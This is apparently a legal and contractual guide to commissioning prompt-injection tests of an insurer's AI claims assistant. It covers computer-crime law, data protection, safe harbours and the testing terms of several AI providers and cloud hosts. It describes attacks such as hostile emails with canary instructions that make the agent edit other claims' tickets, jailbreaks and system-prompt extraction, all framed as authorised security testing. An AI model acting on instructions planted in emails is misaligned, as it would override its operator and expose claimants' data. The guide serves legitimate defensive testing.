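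Before the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren* in 2021, many courts let website owners use the CFAA against people who had merely broken the terms of service. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) reads *Van Buren* as ending that practice. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) is more cautious because the Court did not say that only technical barriers count. The paper also calls the CFAA's application to adversarial attacks on AI a significant open question. The cautious reading is the safer basis for planning a test.

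Some attacks can violate the CFAA without any unauthorised access. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) drew attention to section 1030(a)(5), part of which covers a person who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a protected computer without authorisation. In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar review the case law on what counts as damage. Courts have generally held that reading confidential data does not. But in one case, an appeals court accepted that a union had caused damage when its messages hindered a company's ability to send and receive calls and emails. A single canary in a ticket is unlikely to meet that standard, but several hundred junk tickets might.

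The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Its definition covers accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, while taking care to avoid harm and using the results primarily to promote security or safety. Albert and colleagues point out that this is only a departmental policy, which "could change tomorrow", and that companies can still sue. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy may also leave out some work on AI. A hired tester should treat the policy as a fallback, because a test that everyone in the chain has agreed to does not need its protection.

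### Can a prompt that the model accepts be unauthorised access?

The tester in the example has not stolen a password. The mailbox accepts mail from anyone, and the model processes whatever text it receives. Legal scholars disagree about whether such an attack can still count as hacking.

*When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (Kilovaty, 2024) argues that prompt injection can be a crime. Kilovaty reasons that an AI system's restrictions are code, so a user who deliberately gets around them has entered a part of the system that was closed to them. He compares prompt injection to SQL injection, where the database also accepts the attacker's text. The computer-crime scholar Orin Kerr considers SQL injection illegal. Kilovaty thinks it makes no difference that the model generates the information on the spot instead of fetching it from storage.

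Kilovaty himself acknowledges that it is hard to say whether a model's restrictions are real barriers or speed bumps, in Kerr's terms. The comparison with SQL injection is also weak, because a language model has no boundary between commands and data for an attacker to cross. Kilovaty's examples, such as getting a chatbot to explain how to build a bomb, are jailbreaks, and the restrictions they defeat belong to the provider. An injection against the claims assistant mostly defeats restrictions that the insurer set and can waive.

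Albert and colleagues distinguish attackers by what they were already allowed to do. Someone with no permission to use a model would almost surely violate the CFAA by extracting information from it through prompt injection, even with good motives. Prior consent to the test would remove the problem. For someone already allowed to use the model, the answer depends on whether the input box, the system prompt and the model are separate "areas" of the computer, which *Van Buren* did not settle.

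Some passages in that judgment suggest that liability requires entering a closed area. Albert and colleagues compare the attacker to a thief who stays outside a house and, through a closed door, tricks someone inside into revealing a secret. Other passages refer to obtaining information that is "off limits", which could cover such an attack. Albert and colleagues conclude that liability is plausible but uncertain.

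An indirect injection is harder to fit into the law because the attacker may never use the AI system at all. Khanna, in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, argues that nobody passes through a closed gate. The attacker plants instructions in their own content, and the agent reads them and acts with valid credentials. Khanna wrote the article as an undergraduate and wants the law changed to close this gap, but Albert and colleagues see much the same difficulty, since the person who gains access is an innocent user who didn't intend to. They are also unsure whether plain English counts as a "command". One court has defined the statute's list of transmissions broadly enough to include it. A judge in an earlier case preferred a more technical meaning, but that case settled without a written opinion on the point.

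These reasons why a prosecution might fail are a poor basis for planning a test. Companies have already described prompts as hacking when it served their interests. In 2024, OpenAI told a court that the *New York Times* had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use.

### Who is accessing the computer when an agent acts?

A federal appeals court considered a related question in August 2026. Perplexity makes a browser with an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for its users. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents off the site, and sued when Perplexity did not comply. In March, a trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop.

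Judge Smith, writing for a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, lifted that order in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). The Ninth Circuit covers California and other western states.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to "whoever" accesses a computer. The Ninth Circuit held that this means a person or a company, so the user was accessing Amazon's computers and Perplexity's assistant was only a tool. In September the court rejected a further attempt by Amazon to block the assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), so the ruling stands. It is a preliminary ruling on whether Amazon is likely to win. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says the result could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for a company whose servers contact the website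 directly.

The ruling does not settle who is accessing the ticketing company's server when a tester's email makes the claims assistant change a ticket. If the assistant is a tool, its user could be the insurer or the tester. The insurer deployed it and has a valid account, which suggests that the access was authorised. But the tester chose this particular action and has no permission from the ticketing company. The court had no reason to consider an agent that follows instructions from someone other than its user.

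An older ruling from the same court strengthens the ticketing company's position once it objects. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which users had willingly shared their Facebook logins with another company. The court held that Facebook could still revoke that company's access, and that continuing after a cease-and-desist letter was unauthorised. The Perplexity panel distinguished the case without overruling it. If the ticketing company tells the testers to stop, they should stop at once, whatever the insurer has signed.

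### The UK Computer Misuse Act and its reform

Under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer "to perform any function" with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. Section 17 makes access unauthorised when the person is not entitled to control that kind of access and has no consent from anyone who is. Section 3 separately covers unauthorised acts done with intent to impair a computer, or with recklessness about whether they will impair it.

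This wording seems to fit an indirect injection better than the American text does. A tester whose email makes the assistant open a file has caused a computer to perform a function, and the prosecution would not have to show that anyone got past an access barrier. Much then depends on who is entitled to control access. The insurer can probably consent to a tester reading the insurer's own tickets, but probably not another customer's tickets on the same server.

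The Act has no defence for good-faith security research, so the existing offences apply in full until Parliament passes one. Campaigners have been asking for a defence since at least January 2020, according to a timeline in Computer Weekly. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, the CyberUp Campaign reported. The King's Speech of May 2026 included reform of the Act in a National Security Bill, but Jen Ellis, a cyber policy consultant who advises the government, told The Record that the proposal was "much narrower" than the legal safe harbour researchers had hoped for.

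The reform matters most to people who test systems without an invitation. A hired tester can more simply rely on section 17, which already allows access with consent from the right person. The insurer in the example pays claims in euros, so its lawyers also have to check national law in the EU. A 2013 EU directive similarly treats access as "without right" if the owner or another right holder has not authorised it, or if national law does not permit it.

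### Crime, breach of contract and data protection

A test that involves no crime can still breach a contract. In the Perplexity case, the court said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, quotes the footnote in his comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). The court also left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, such as tort (a civil wrong that does not depend on a contract).

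A contract dispute is probably the more immediate risk for the insurer. The test traffic goes through the insurer's own account with the model host, so any breach of the terms would be the insurer's, even if an outside tester wrote the emails. The host or provider could suspend the account without going to court, and the claims assistant would stop working for everyone. Other civil claims are also possible. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend describes a lawsuit filed in Massachusetts in June 2025 that alleged someone had used prompt injection to extract the plaintiff's trade secrets.

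Permission from the ticketing company or the model provider does not meet the insurer's data-protection duties. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the insurer needs a legal basis for using claimants' data in a test. The regulation recognises network security as a legitimate interest, which can serve as that basis without each claimant's consent, but the insurer has to weigh that interest against the claimants' rights. The insurer also needs a contract with the tester that governs what the tester does with the data.

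A successful attack can also expose real data. If the assistant sends one claimant's medical report to a garage, the insurer may have a personal-data breach that it must report to the regulator within 72 hours. HackerOne suggests that clear written authorisation may help distinguish a test from a reportable breach, though it says some privacy laws are unclear on this. The argument is reasonable when an authorised tester sees the file, but much weaker when the file reaches a garage uninvolved in the test. The insurer can avoid most of this problem by testing with invented claimants.

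### The attempt to change copyright law

Copyright law is also relevant because AI services are software. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A wilful violation for commercial advantage or private financial gain can be a crime, which could apply to a tester who charges a fee. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and one for good-faith security research already existed when AI researchers asked for one of their own.

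The petition sought an exemption to protect research into bias in generative AI, and supporters wanted it to cover research into safety and trustworthiness more widely. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) lists the Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner among the supporters. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre also backed the exemption but warned that it would not be enough because researchers could still face claims under the CFAA and other laws.

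The Librarian of Congress refused the exemption in October 2024, on the Copyright Office's recommendation. The office concluded that the obstacles researchers described came largely from the companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption from section 1201 would not remove. The next round of decisions is due in 2027. The refusal has little effect on a client testing only for security flaws, because the older exemption remains. However, neither exemption would override a provider's terms of service.

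### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is an organisation's public promise not to take legal action against people who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules. Software companies have offered them for years. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024) that AI developers extend the idea to research on any unwanted model behaviour. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest research. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support.

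Under the proposal's legal safe harbour, a developer would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, make no DMCA claim over circumvention, and waive any conflicting terms for that research. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith. Under the technical safe harbour, the developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would offer an appeals process and reinstate accounts suspended by mistake. Longpre and colleagues insist that the developer should not be the sole judge of good faith.

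A company's promise not to sue gives a researcher only civil protection, since the company cannot promise that the state will not prosecute. A statement that the research is authorised could also help in a criminal case, because lack of authorisation is part of the main CFAA offences, but it would cover only the systems of the company that made it.

HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward researchers for reporting flaws, turned the idea into a standard text in January 2026. An organisation that adopts its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor agrees to:

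- treat good-faith AI research as authorised activity
- refrain from legal action over it
- grant limited exemptions from terms of service that would forbid it
- support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised research

HackerOne's guidance adds that an adopter should not decide alone what counts as good faith and may not withdraw the protection retroactively. Adoption does not change a programme's scope, so assets that were out of scope remain out of scope.

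The promise covers only AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls (HackerOne, 2026), so it gives limited protection when a system is built on a hosted model. If the insurer adopts it, the insurer promises not to sue a researcher who attacks the claims assistant. The model provider has made no such promise and can still close an account or bring a claim. The insurer's promised support would help the researcher in that dispute, but the insurer cannot give permission on the provider's behalf.

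A provider can adopt the same text for its own models, which would help with the fourth step of the email's journey but not the sixth, at the ticketing company. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for conventional security research by default in new programmes, but customers must opt in to the AI version, so testers should check each company's programme page to see whether it has done so.

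## What do model providers and cloud hosts allow in their terms?

Where no safe harbour applies, the insurer has to rely on each company's ordinary terms. Microsoft encourages customers to attack AI systems in their own accounts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have clauses aimed at people who attack their products, and the insurer has to work out whether those clauses cover a test of its own application.

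More than one company's terms can apply at once. Suppose the claims assistant runs on Anthropic's model Claude, and the insurer reaches it through Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers customers who come through cloud providers and authorised resellers, as well as the end users of products built on Claude. The tester who emails the claims address may count as an end user. AWS also has its own terms, so the insurer must comply with both companies' terms. Hosts also pass on OpenAI's rules, as the data platform Databricks does by reproducing a 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* in its documentation.

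### What the clauses forbid

As it stood on 26 November 2026, Anthropic's policy bans prompt injection without Anthropic's prior authorisation. Under the heading "Do Not Abuse Our Platform", it prohibits users from intentionally bypassing or interfering with "capabilities, restrictions, or guardrails established within our products". It lists "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs (e.g., jailbreaking or prompt injection)" as one way of doing so.

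Anthropic's allowance for security research does not give that authorisation. It covers legal research on systems that the user owns or operates, or has the system owner's authorisation to test. But it begins "This section does not prohibit", so it applies only to its own section, which is about breaking into computers and networks. It mainly helps people who use Claude to test something else, such as a tester who asks Claude to look for weaknesses in the insurer's web application. A hostile email sent to the claims assistant is an attack on Claude itself, so the ban in the other section still applies.

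The same limit can apply to a tester who uses Claude to prepare the test. The fraud section of Anthropic's policy forbids creating falsified documents and has no exception for security research. A tester who asks Claude for a convincing false repair estimate could therefore breach the policy before sending anything to the insurer.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". Neither has a definition or an example. Both phrases were already in Databricks' 2025 copy. OpenAI can grant "specific partners" exceptions case by case. These cover only the approved partner, use and conditions, and may require written terms.

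OpenAI's business customers also accept a services agreement. The May 2025 version forbids them to interfere with or disrupt its services, for example by getting around rate limits or bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations for the Services". They must not permit users of their applications to do these things either. According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, a newer version took effect on 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026) shows it still in place on 21 October. The clause on protective measures is probably still in the newer version, since OpenAI kept it word for word in a version for US government customers approved in April 2026.

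An older version of the usage policy may still bind the insurer. Under the May 2025 agreement, the applicable version is the one in force at the start of the agreement, the most recent order form, or the last renewal, whichever is latest. An insurer that renewed in March 2026 may therefore still be under the previous policy. The difference is probably small for prompt injection, but the insurer should save a copy of the version that applies.

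Google has separate rules for consumers and businesses. Its consumer terms forbid prompt injection except as part of Google's own safety and bug-testing programmes, which do not cover a test commissioned by an insurer. Google's guidance on enforcing its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* lists prompt injection as an example of an attempt to circumvent safety protections. These rules matter to a tester who rehearses attacks in the consumer Gemini app before using them on the client's system.

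An insurer that uses Gemini through Google Cloud has to read the Cloud acceptable use policy, which does not mention prompt injection. Google forbids customers to test "the Services" for "limitations or vulnerabilities", to reverse-engineer them for that purpose, or to get around filters, unless their agreement expressly permits it. Customers must not let third parties do so either, which would include a hired tester. The wording is the same in the versions dated 13 October 2025 (Google, 2025) and 9 February 2026 (Google, 2026). The text that replaced them is undated.

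### Does a harmless canary breach these clauses?

The false repair estimate tells the assistant to write a canary into the ticket for another claim. If the attack works, the model produces an ordinary ticket update that contains nothing its provider forbids.

Read narrowly, Anthropic's clause would not cover the insurer's test. The clause names prompt injection as a way of getting "harmful outputs", and a canary in a test ticket harms nobody. The clause also applies only to restrictions that Anthropic has established in its products, and it was the insurer that decided strangers may not edit other people's tickets.

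The broad reading relies on an earlier part of the sentence, where Anthropic forbids people to bypass or interfere with guardrails. The word "including" suggests that harmful output is only one example. If Anthropic has trained Claude to disregard instructions hidden in emails, that training is arguably a guardrail, and the tester is trying to bypass it. The test would then be forbidden even if the canary is harmless.

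Whether OpenAI's terms allow this test depends largely on who has to solicit it. The insurer asked for the test, but in a company's rules for its own services, "unsolicited" more naturally means that the company did not ask. On that reading, the insurer would have to argue that this is a security test and not "safety testing". The distinction between the two is not settled. Many people use "safety" for harmful content and dangerous abilities, and "security" for attacks such as injection, but the Japan AI Safety Institute's red-teaming guide includes attacks on a whole system under AI safety.

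The insurer has a better case on "circumventing our safeguards", because it wrote the system prompt itself. OpenAI could reply that training the model to prioritize the system prompt over text in an email is one of its safeguards. The services agreement raises the same question with the wider term "protective measures". There the insurer can also argue that the agreement prohibits bypassing these measures only as a form of interference or disruption. One email with a canary disrupts nothing at OpenAI. On the broad reading, however, OpenAI listed bypassing because it regards every bypass as interference.

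OpenAI's November policy also says that customers may use its models for "model evaluation and benchmarking". That permission applies only within the policy's rules on training other models, so it helps the insurer less than it seems to.

Google's clause is also ambiguous. On the narrow reading, the insurer is testing its own application, while "the Services" are what Google sells. Crucial Exams' *GCP Professional Cloud Architect Practice Question* supports this reading. According to its model answer, Google lets customers penetration-test their own workloads without notifying it, if they follow the acceptable use policy. An exam-preparation site is weak evidence of what Google permits, but the distinction makes sense because almost any test of a cloud application sends traffic through the services underneath it.

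On the broad reading, the hosted model is one of those services, and a successful injection exposes a limitation in it. Taken literally, this would also forbid a customer from measuring how often Gemini misreads a repair estimate. Google evidently permits some testing of that kind, since it recorded a clarification of customers' benchmark-testing rights in December 2025. The insurer would still need to find terms in its agreement that cover an attack, because an attack is not a benchmark.

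For a canary test, the narrow reading of Google's clause seems better. Anthropic's wording supports both readings about equally, and the insurer's position is weakest under OpenAI's wording, "unsolicited safety testing". Courts in many countries interpret unclear standard terms against the company that wrote them, but a favourable ruling a year later would not help an insurer whose account the provider has already suspended. The insurer should plan on the broad reading and ask for permission, explaining that the test seeks no forbidden content.

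It also has to keep the test within that description. A tester whose plain injection fails may use a jailbreak technique to overcome the model's refusal. The goal is still a canary, but the tester is now deliberately working against the provider's safety training, which makes the narrow reading much harder to defend.

### Techniques that leave less room for argument

**Jailbreaks** breach Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms on either reading, unless the provider has agreed to them. The insurer learns very little about whether a garage can alter a claim by testing whether someone can talk the model into describing a bomb. An insurer that fears its assistant might threaten or abuse a claimant has a better reason to test for forbidden output, and should ask for permission separately.

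**Extraction of hidden text.** The insurer wrote its system prompt, and under OpenAI's services agreement a customer keeps ownership of its input. Extracting that prompt is therefore easier to defend than extracting something that belongs to OpenAI. The November policy forbids circumventing safeguards to extract "protected reasoning", apparently the hidden reasoning that the model produces on the way to an answer. The services agreement separately forbids attacks that try to copy the model. A test plan worded only as "attempt to extract hidden text" could cover all three, so the plan should name the system prompt as the target.

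None of the clauses sets a number of attempts at which a test becomes abuse. OpenAI forbids customers to get around rate limits, so testers may have to spread a hundred runs over several hours. Anthropic forbids people to create several accounts to avoid detection or to use a different account after a ban, so if it bans the test account partway through, the testers cannot simply continue from another.

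OpenAI's agreement forbids customers to transfer API keys to a third party or share their account credentials. An outside tester is a third party, so the insurer should not send its production key to the security firm. The tester can work through the claims mailbox and the AI gateway, using a gateway login that the insurer issues. If the tester needs direct access to OpenAI's services, the insurer can set up a separate user account, which the agreement allows for consultants.

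The client is also responsible for what its agent does after an attack succeeds. Anthropic makes users responsible for keeping their agents within the policy, including when the agents act through tools and connected systems. If a test email causes the assistant to send spam to real garages, the insurer could be in breach even though Anthropic had authorised the injection.

### What Microsoft and AWS permit as hosts

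In its undated rules of engagement for security tests, Microsoft encourages attempts to "break out of AI system boundaries", for example by bypassing restrictions in a system prompt. Customers may test only their own tenant, meaning their own area of Microsoft's cloud, or assets that they have explicit authorisation to test. Microsoft has therefore clarified, for its own platform, most of what the other companies leave unclear about a canary test.

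Since June 2017, tests on Azure, Microsoft's general cloud platform, have not needed Microsoft's approval. An outside tester needs explicit written authorisation from the owner of the resources, and Microsoft will not grant it on the customer's behalf. If the insurer uses Claude through a Microsoft service, it still needs Anthropic's authorisation, because Anthropic applies its policy to customers on other companies' clouds.

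Microsoft's ban on going beyond the first proof of concept is harder to apply. If the canary shows that an email can control the ticket tool, the tester may want to find out whether the same email can produce a payment proposal. Microsoft's Azure guidance describes the ban as protecting Microsoft's own online services, which would leave the tester free to follow an attack through the insurer's application. The rules themselves are broader and forbid using a discovered vulnerability for anything beyond identifying and reporting it. Microsoft says the rules take precedence over its guidance.

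The testers need to work out whose flaw they have found. If the insurer's code gives the assistant too much power, they have a reasonable case for continuing to the payment queue. If Microsoft's platform mixed untrusted text with the agent's instructions, as it did in ShareLeak, they should stop and report the flaw to Microsoft. If they can't tell, they should find out before trying the next step.

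Microsoft also forbids using its services for phishing or other social engineering against others. A test that tries to deceive the insurer's staff with a false claim could fall under this ban if the testers send the claim from Azure, even if the claims department has approved the test.

AWS tells Bedrock customers to test their applications for prompt injection, but Bedrock does not seem to be on its list of services open to penetration tests. The AWS documentation page *Penetration Testing* says customers may test "certain services" and refers them to a separate policy. An older answer on AWS's question-and-answer site, *Penetration testing for Amazon API Gateway and AWS Lambda functions*, lists services for running software, storing data and handling web traffic. A security vendor's newer summary, *AWS penetration testing*, adds two container services. Neither includes Bedrock, but both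 are second-hand and AWS's list has grown over time, so the insurer should check AWS's own policy before signing the scope.

AWS's *Load and penetration / security testing policies for Connect Customer* states that the company does not support any customer security or penetration tests of Amazon Connect, its contact-centre service. It cites the risk of damage and notes that Connect is not on the list of permitted services. Treating absence from the list as a ban, as AWS does for Connect, would also rule out tests of Bedrock.

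The advice to Bedrock customers still makes sense if the target is the application and Bedrock only processes its text. In a 2022 copy of its testing policy, AWS forbids customers to assess its infrastructure or "the AWS services themselves". The insurer could therefore send a hostile email through its own application, but could not try to reach another customer's prompts inside Bedrock. It is less clear whether the policy allows tests of Bedrock's built-in filters, because the insurer chooses their settings and needs to know whether they stop an attack, but AWS owns the technology behind them. The insurer should wait for AWS's answer before including tests aimed at those filters in the scope.

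If the insurer later adds a telephone line that runs on Connect, its testers will not be able to attack the assistant by voice over that line. They could instead give the application an invented call transcript. That would test how the assistant responds to hostile words, but it would miss any flaw in how Connect handles the call.

### Detection and suspension

Providers use software to look for prohibited use, and it scans the hostile text without access to the insurer's signed rules of engagement. Anthropic has a team that runs detection and monitoring, and Google uses automated systems and human reviewers. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* also describes automated detection, and lists attempts to circumvent safeguards among the uses OpenAI may prohibit.

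A cloud host may look for breaches of the model provider's terms as well as its own. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Bedrock may use automated mechanisms to detect violations of third-party model providers' policies. An insurer that tests Claude through Bedrock could therefore hear from AWS about a suspected breach of Anthropic's rules. AWS also holds the customer responsible for what its end users send.

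Anthropic can warn a user, or slow, limit, suspend or terminate their access, if it only suspects a violation. It also states that a block by one of its real-time safeguards does not by itself indicate that the user broke the policy. Testers should therefore record a block as a test result, not as evidence of a breach. They should also watch for slower responses, since they could mistake an account restriction for a defence in the insurer's application.

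OpenAI's May 2025 agreement gives three grounds for limiting or suspending a customer's access:

- the law requires it
- the customer has violated the agreement or OpenAI's policies
- OpenAI needs to prevent or end a "Security Emergency"

The last term is broad, covering any use that could reasonably lead to a security risk, a credible risk of harm, infringement of someone's rights, or liability. OpenAI will make reasonable efforts to notify the customer before a suspension, but may suspend without notice where necessary. It will also make reasonable efforts to limit the suspension to what the emergency requires.

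A separate test account might not protect the live claims assistant, because OpenAI can suspend "Customer's access to the Services", which could include every account the insurer holds. If the problem lies with one end user, OpenAI can instead ask the customer to suspend that person, and intervenes if the customer does not act promptly. An insurer that can identify the tester's traffic and stop it quickly is in a better position to ask OpenAI to leave the rest of the service running.

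Google Cloud customers who break the acceptable use policy also risk suspension or termination. Google added a section on generative AI safety and abuse to the suspension terms in October 2024. Under its generative AI policy, Google notifies people when it confirms a violation, and may restrict their use of its AI products or their whole Google account after repeated violations. People can appeal a restriction, and OpenAI offers appeals too.

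Microsoft reserves the right to interrupt an attack even when it is part of a valid test. If Azure's abuse detection flags a test that follows the rules, the customer should reply with its authorisation and a description of the activity in scope. Microsoft says that having these documents ready "significantly shortens this process". When AWS receives an abuse report about a test, it forwards the report and asks the customer to explain the cause and what it has done to prevent a repeat. The insurer's contact for the test therefore needs access to the inbox that receives these notices.

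### Who pays if a test breaches the terms?

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has two separate limits on liability. It stops either side from claiming indirect losses, such as lost profits, and it caps each side's total liability at the amount the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If the insurer paid OpenAI $300,000 over that period and OpenAI says that a test broke its policies, the cap would be $300,000.

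A customer that breaches the restrictions in section 3.3 loses the first protection but keeps the cap. That section requires customers to follow OpenAI's policies, so "unsolicited safety testing" would be a breach. OpenAI could then claim lost profits from the insurer, but no more than $300,000 in total.

The cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, a party's duty to indemnify the other, or unpaid fees. Wilful misconduct is a serious concern for a penetration test because testers attack on purpose. If the insurer knew about the ban, had no reasonable argument that the test was allowed, and went ahead anyway, OpenAI could argue that neither limit applied. A written legal opinion from before the test would help the insurer answer that argument. Under the May 2025 agreement, Irish law governs contracts with customers in the European Economic Area.

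ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) shows that the newer agreement has the same exceptions to the cap, so a breach of the restrictions still does not lift the cap by itself. The government version of April 2026 also still exposes a customer who breaches the restrictions to claims for indirect losses. The ordinary version probably does too, but the insurer should check the copy it signed.

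The indemnity could cost the customer more than compensating OpenAI for its own losses. It is a promise to cover OpenAI's liabilities in certain legal proceedings brought by third parties. These include claims related to a use that breached the agreement, and claims related to the customer's application or content even if nobody broke a rule. If a test email made the assistant send a claimant's medical report to a garage, and the claimant sued OpenAI, the insurer might have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages, without a cap. OpenAI's permission for the test would not change the indemnity unless the permission included such a change.

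OpenAI will change its indemnity and suspension clauses for some customers. Its terms for the US government remove the customer's duty to indemnify OpenAI and allow suspension only for legal requirements or security emergencies, not for policy violations. A private insurer should not expect the same terms, since US agencies have their own legal reasons to refuse open-ended indemnities.

A test can also affect the protection that a provider gives its customers. In its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, OpenAI promises to cover API customers if someone claims that the model's output infringes their intellectual property. The promise does not apply if the customer disabled, ignored or failed to use relevant safety features that OpenAI provides. The insurer can switch off its own filters without losing this cover, but if it switches off OpenAI's, it should keep the output out of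 live claims and publications.

Microsoft's rules mention legal action as well as suspension, but the company offers a legal safe harbour to individuals who test in good faith. AWS is stricter about load tests of Amazon Connect, which measure how the service handles heavy traffic. Even when AWS has approved such a test in writing, the customer is responsible for any damage to AWS, its other customers or third parties. A provider could attach a similar condition to its permission for an injection test.

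### Permission by company and technique

The canary column covers attacks made only through the client's application that seek no forbidden content. "Own service" means the company's servers and platform, excluding the client's application.

| Company and terms | Harmless canary injection | Attempt to produce forbidden content | Attack on the company's own service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, usage policy as of 26 November 2026 | Unclear; ask for authorisation | Forbidden without authorisation | Forbidden without authorisation |
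| OpenAI, policy effective 20 November 2026 | Unclear; ask for an exception | Forbidden without an exception | Forbidden without an exception |
| Google, consumer terms | Only in Google's testing programmes | Only in Google's testing programmes | Only in Google's testing programmes |
| Google, Cloud policy, undated; same clause on 9 February 2026 | Probably allowed, but unclear | Forbidden if it evades filtering, unless the agreement permits it | Forbidden unless the agreement permits it |
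| Microsoft, rules of engagement, undated | Encouraged in the client's own tenant | Bypassing restrictions is encouraged in the client's own tenant; other service terms still apply | Some tests allowed; stop at the first proof and report it |
| AWS, Bedrock guidance, undated, and 2022 copy of the testing policy | AWS advises application tests; the model provider's terms also apply | Depends on the model provider's terms | Forbidden |
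| AWS, Amazon Connect policy, undated | Forbidden through Connect | Forbidden through Connect | Forbidden |

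## How is a provider's permission obtained and written into the contract?

The claims assistant runs on Claude, so the insurer should have Anthropic's written agreement before testers send the assistant hidden instructions. Most AI company programmes that seem to give this permission don't. They offer other things, such as fewer refusals for testers who use the model as a tool, or rewards for finding flaws in the company's own products, so a client can pass a long review for one of these programmes and still lack permission for its test.

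### Asking for a written exception

Anthropic's usage policy mentions prior authorisation but not how to apply, what evidence to send or how long to wait. OpenAI gives slightly more detail, saying that it considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitment to comply. Its only published example concerns national security, intelligence and law enforcement, so a claims assistant would be an unusual case. A Google Cloud customer would probably have to negotiate an amendment to the agreement to get express permission.

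The insurer should make the request itself, because its account is at risk. It can ask its account manager who has the power to grant an exception, since a friendly reply from a support desk may not bind the company. The request should include:

- the application, account, model version and host
- the tester's name, the dates and the addresses that test emails will come from
- each technique and the maximum number of attempts
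- the canary actions that count as success
- what the testers will not attempt, such as reaching other customers' data
- a contact who can stop the test at any hour

The insurer should also ask whether testers may use jailbreak wording to reach the same canary if the model refuses a plain injection, because testers are likely to face that choice on the first day.

OpenRouter, a reseller that offers many companies' models through one account, has the clearest process. According to OpenRouter's *Red Teaming*, customers email a description of their use case, the models and providers they want to test, the techniques they plan to use and the expected timeline. Approval usually takes five business days and is at OpenRouter's discretion. Customers need approval for prompt-injection tests as well as jailbreaks, and those who test without it risk a ban from the provider or from the whole platform.

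OpenRouter says that approval lets it coordinate with providers and prevent them from flagging the account. It doesn't promise that each provider has waived its own terms, so the client should ask for a reply that names the providers that agreed. Even under zero data retention, where a service does not store prompts after processing them, safety classifiers can still flag a test prompt while it is in memory.

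### OpenAI's programmes and the bug bounties

OpenAI offers enterprise customers a managed service for red-teaming their AI applications and agents. OpenAI's *Red teaming* tells customers to submit only assets that they own or have express authorisation to test, but gives no application steps or waiting time. A test that OpenAI runs itself is unlikely to count as "unsolicited", but a client that also wants its own tester to attack the application should still get an exception in writing. The client may want an outside tester because OpenAI would be judging an application built on its own model.

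On the same page, OpenAI recommends Promptfoo, an open-source program that generates hostile test cases, to developers in general. This is good evidence that OpenAI does not mean to forbid every test of a customer's own application. But developer documentation does not amend the usage policy, and a client with a live service should not rely on the documentation alone.

OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes the programme of the same name as the governance model for Daybreak, the company's suite of cybersecurity products. Approved users get fewer refusals from supported models when they do authorised security work. OpenAI offers two tiers: Daybreak Blue, for work such as malware analysis and checking patches, and Daybreak Red, for advanced security assessments. Individuals can apply only for Blue. A company's administrator submits its application, and OpenAI may ask about the company's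 security capabilities and planned work. OpenAI does not publish a waiting time.

A testing firm can use Daybreak on a client's system if the client explicitly authorises the test, but OpenAI forbids customers from enabling it for customer-facing applications. Daybreak therefore helps testers prepare an attack but does not give them permission to attack an assistant that runs on an OpenAI model.

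Joining can also add to a firm's liability. The participant terms that OpenAI published under the programme's older name allow members to give access only to their own staff, and allow OpenAI to suspend members without a refund. Members must cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if someone uses their credentials in breach of the terms. The usual limits on a customer's liability do not apply, so a testing firm should check its insurance before it accepts.

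Some bug bounties accept prompt injections, but only against the company's own products, so none of the three programmes described here would let the insurer's testers attack the claims assistant. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of injections that hijack one of its agents and cause a harmful action or a leak, if the attack works at least half the time. Under Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, researchers can earn up to $30,000, but they typically earn nothing for an injection that affects only the attacker or only leaks the system prompt. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for jailbreaks that reliably extract dangerous biological information. Its participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, which would be a problem for testers who owe their client a full report.

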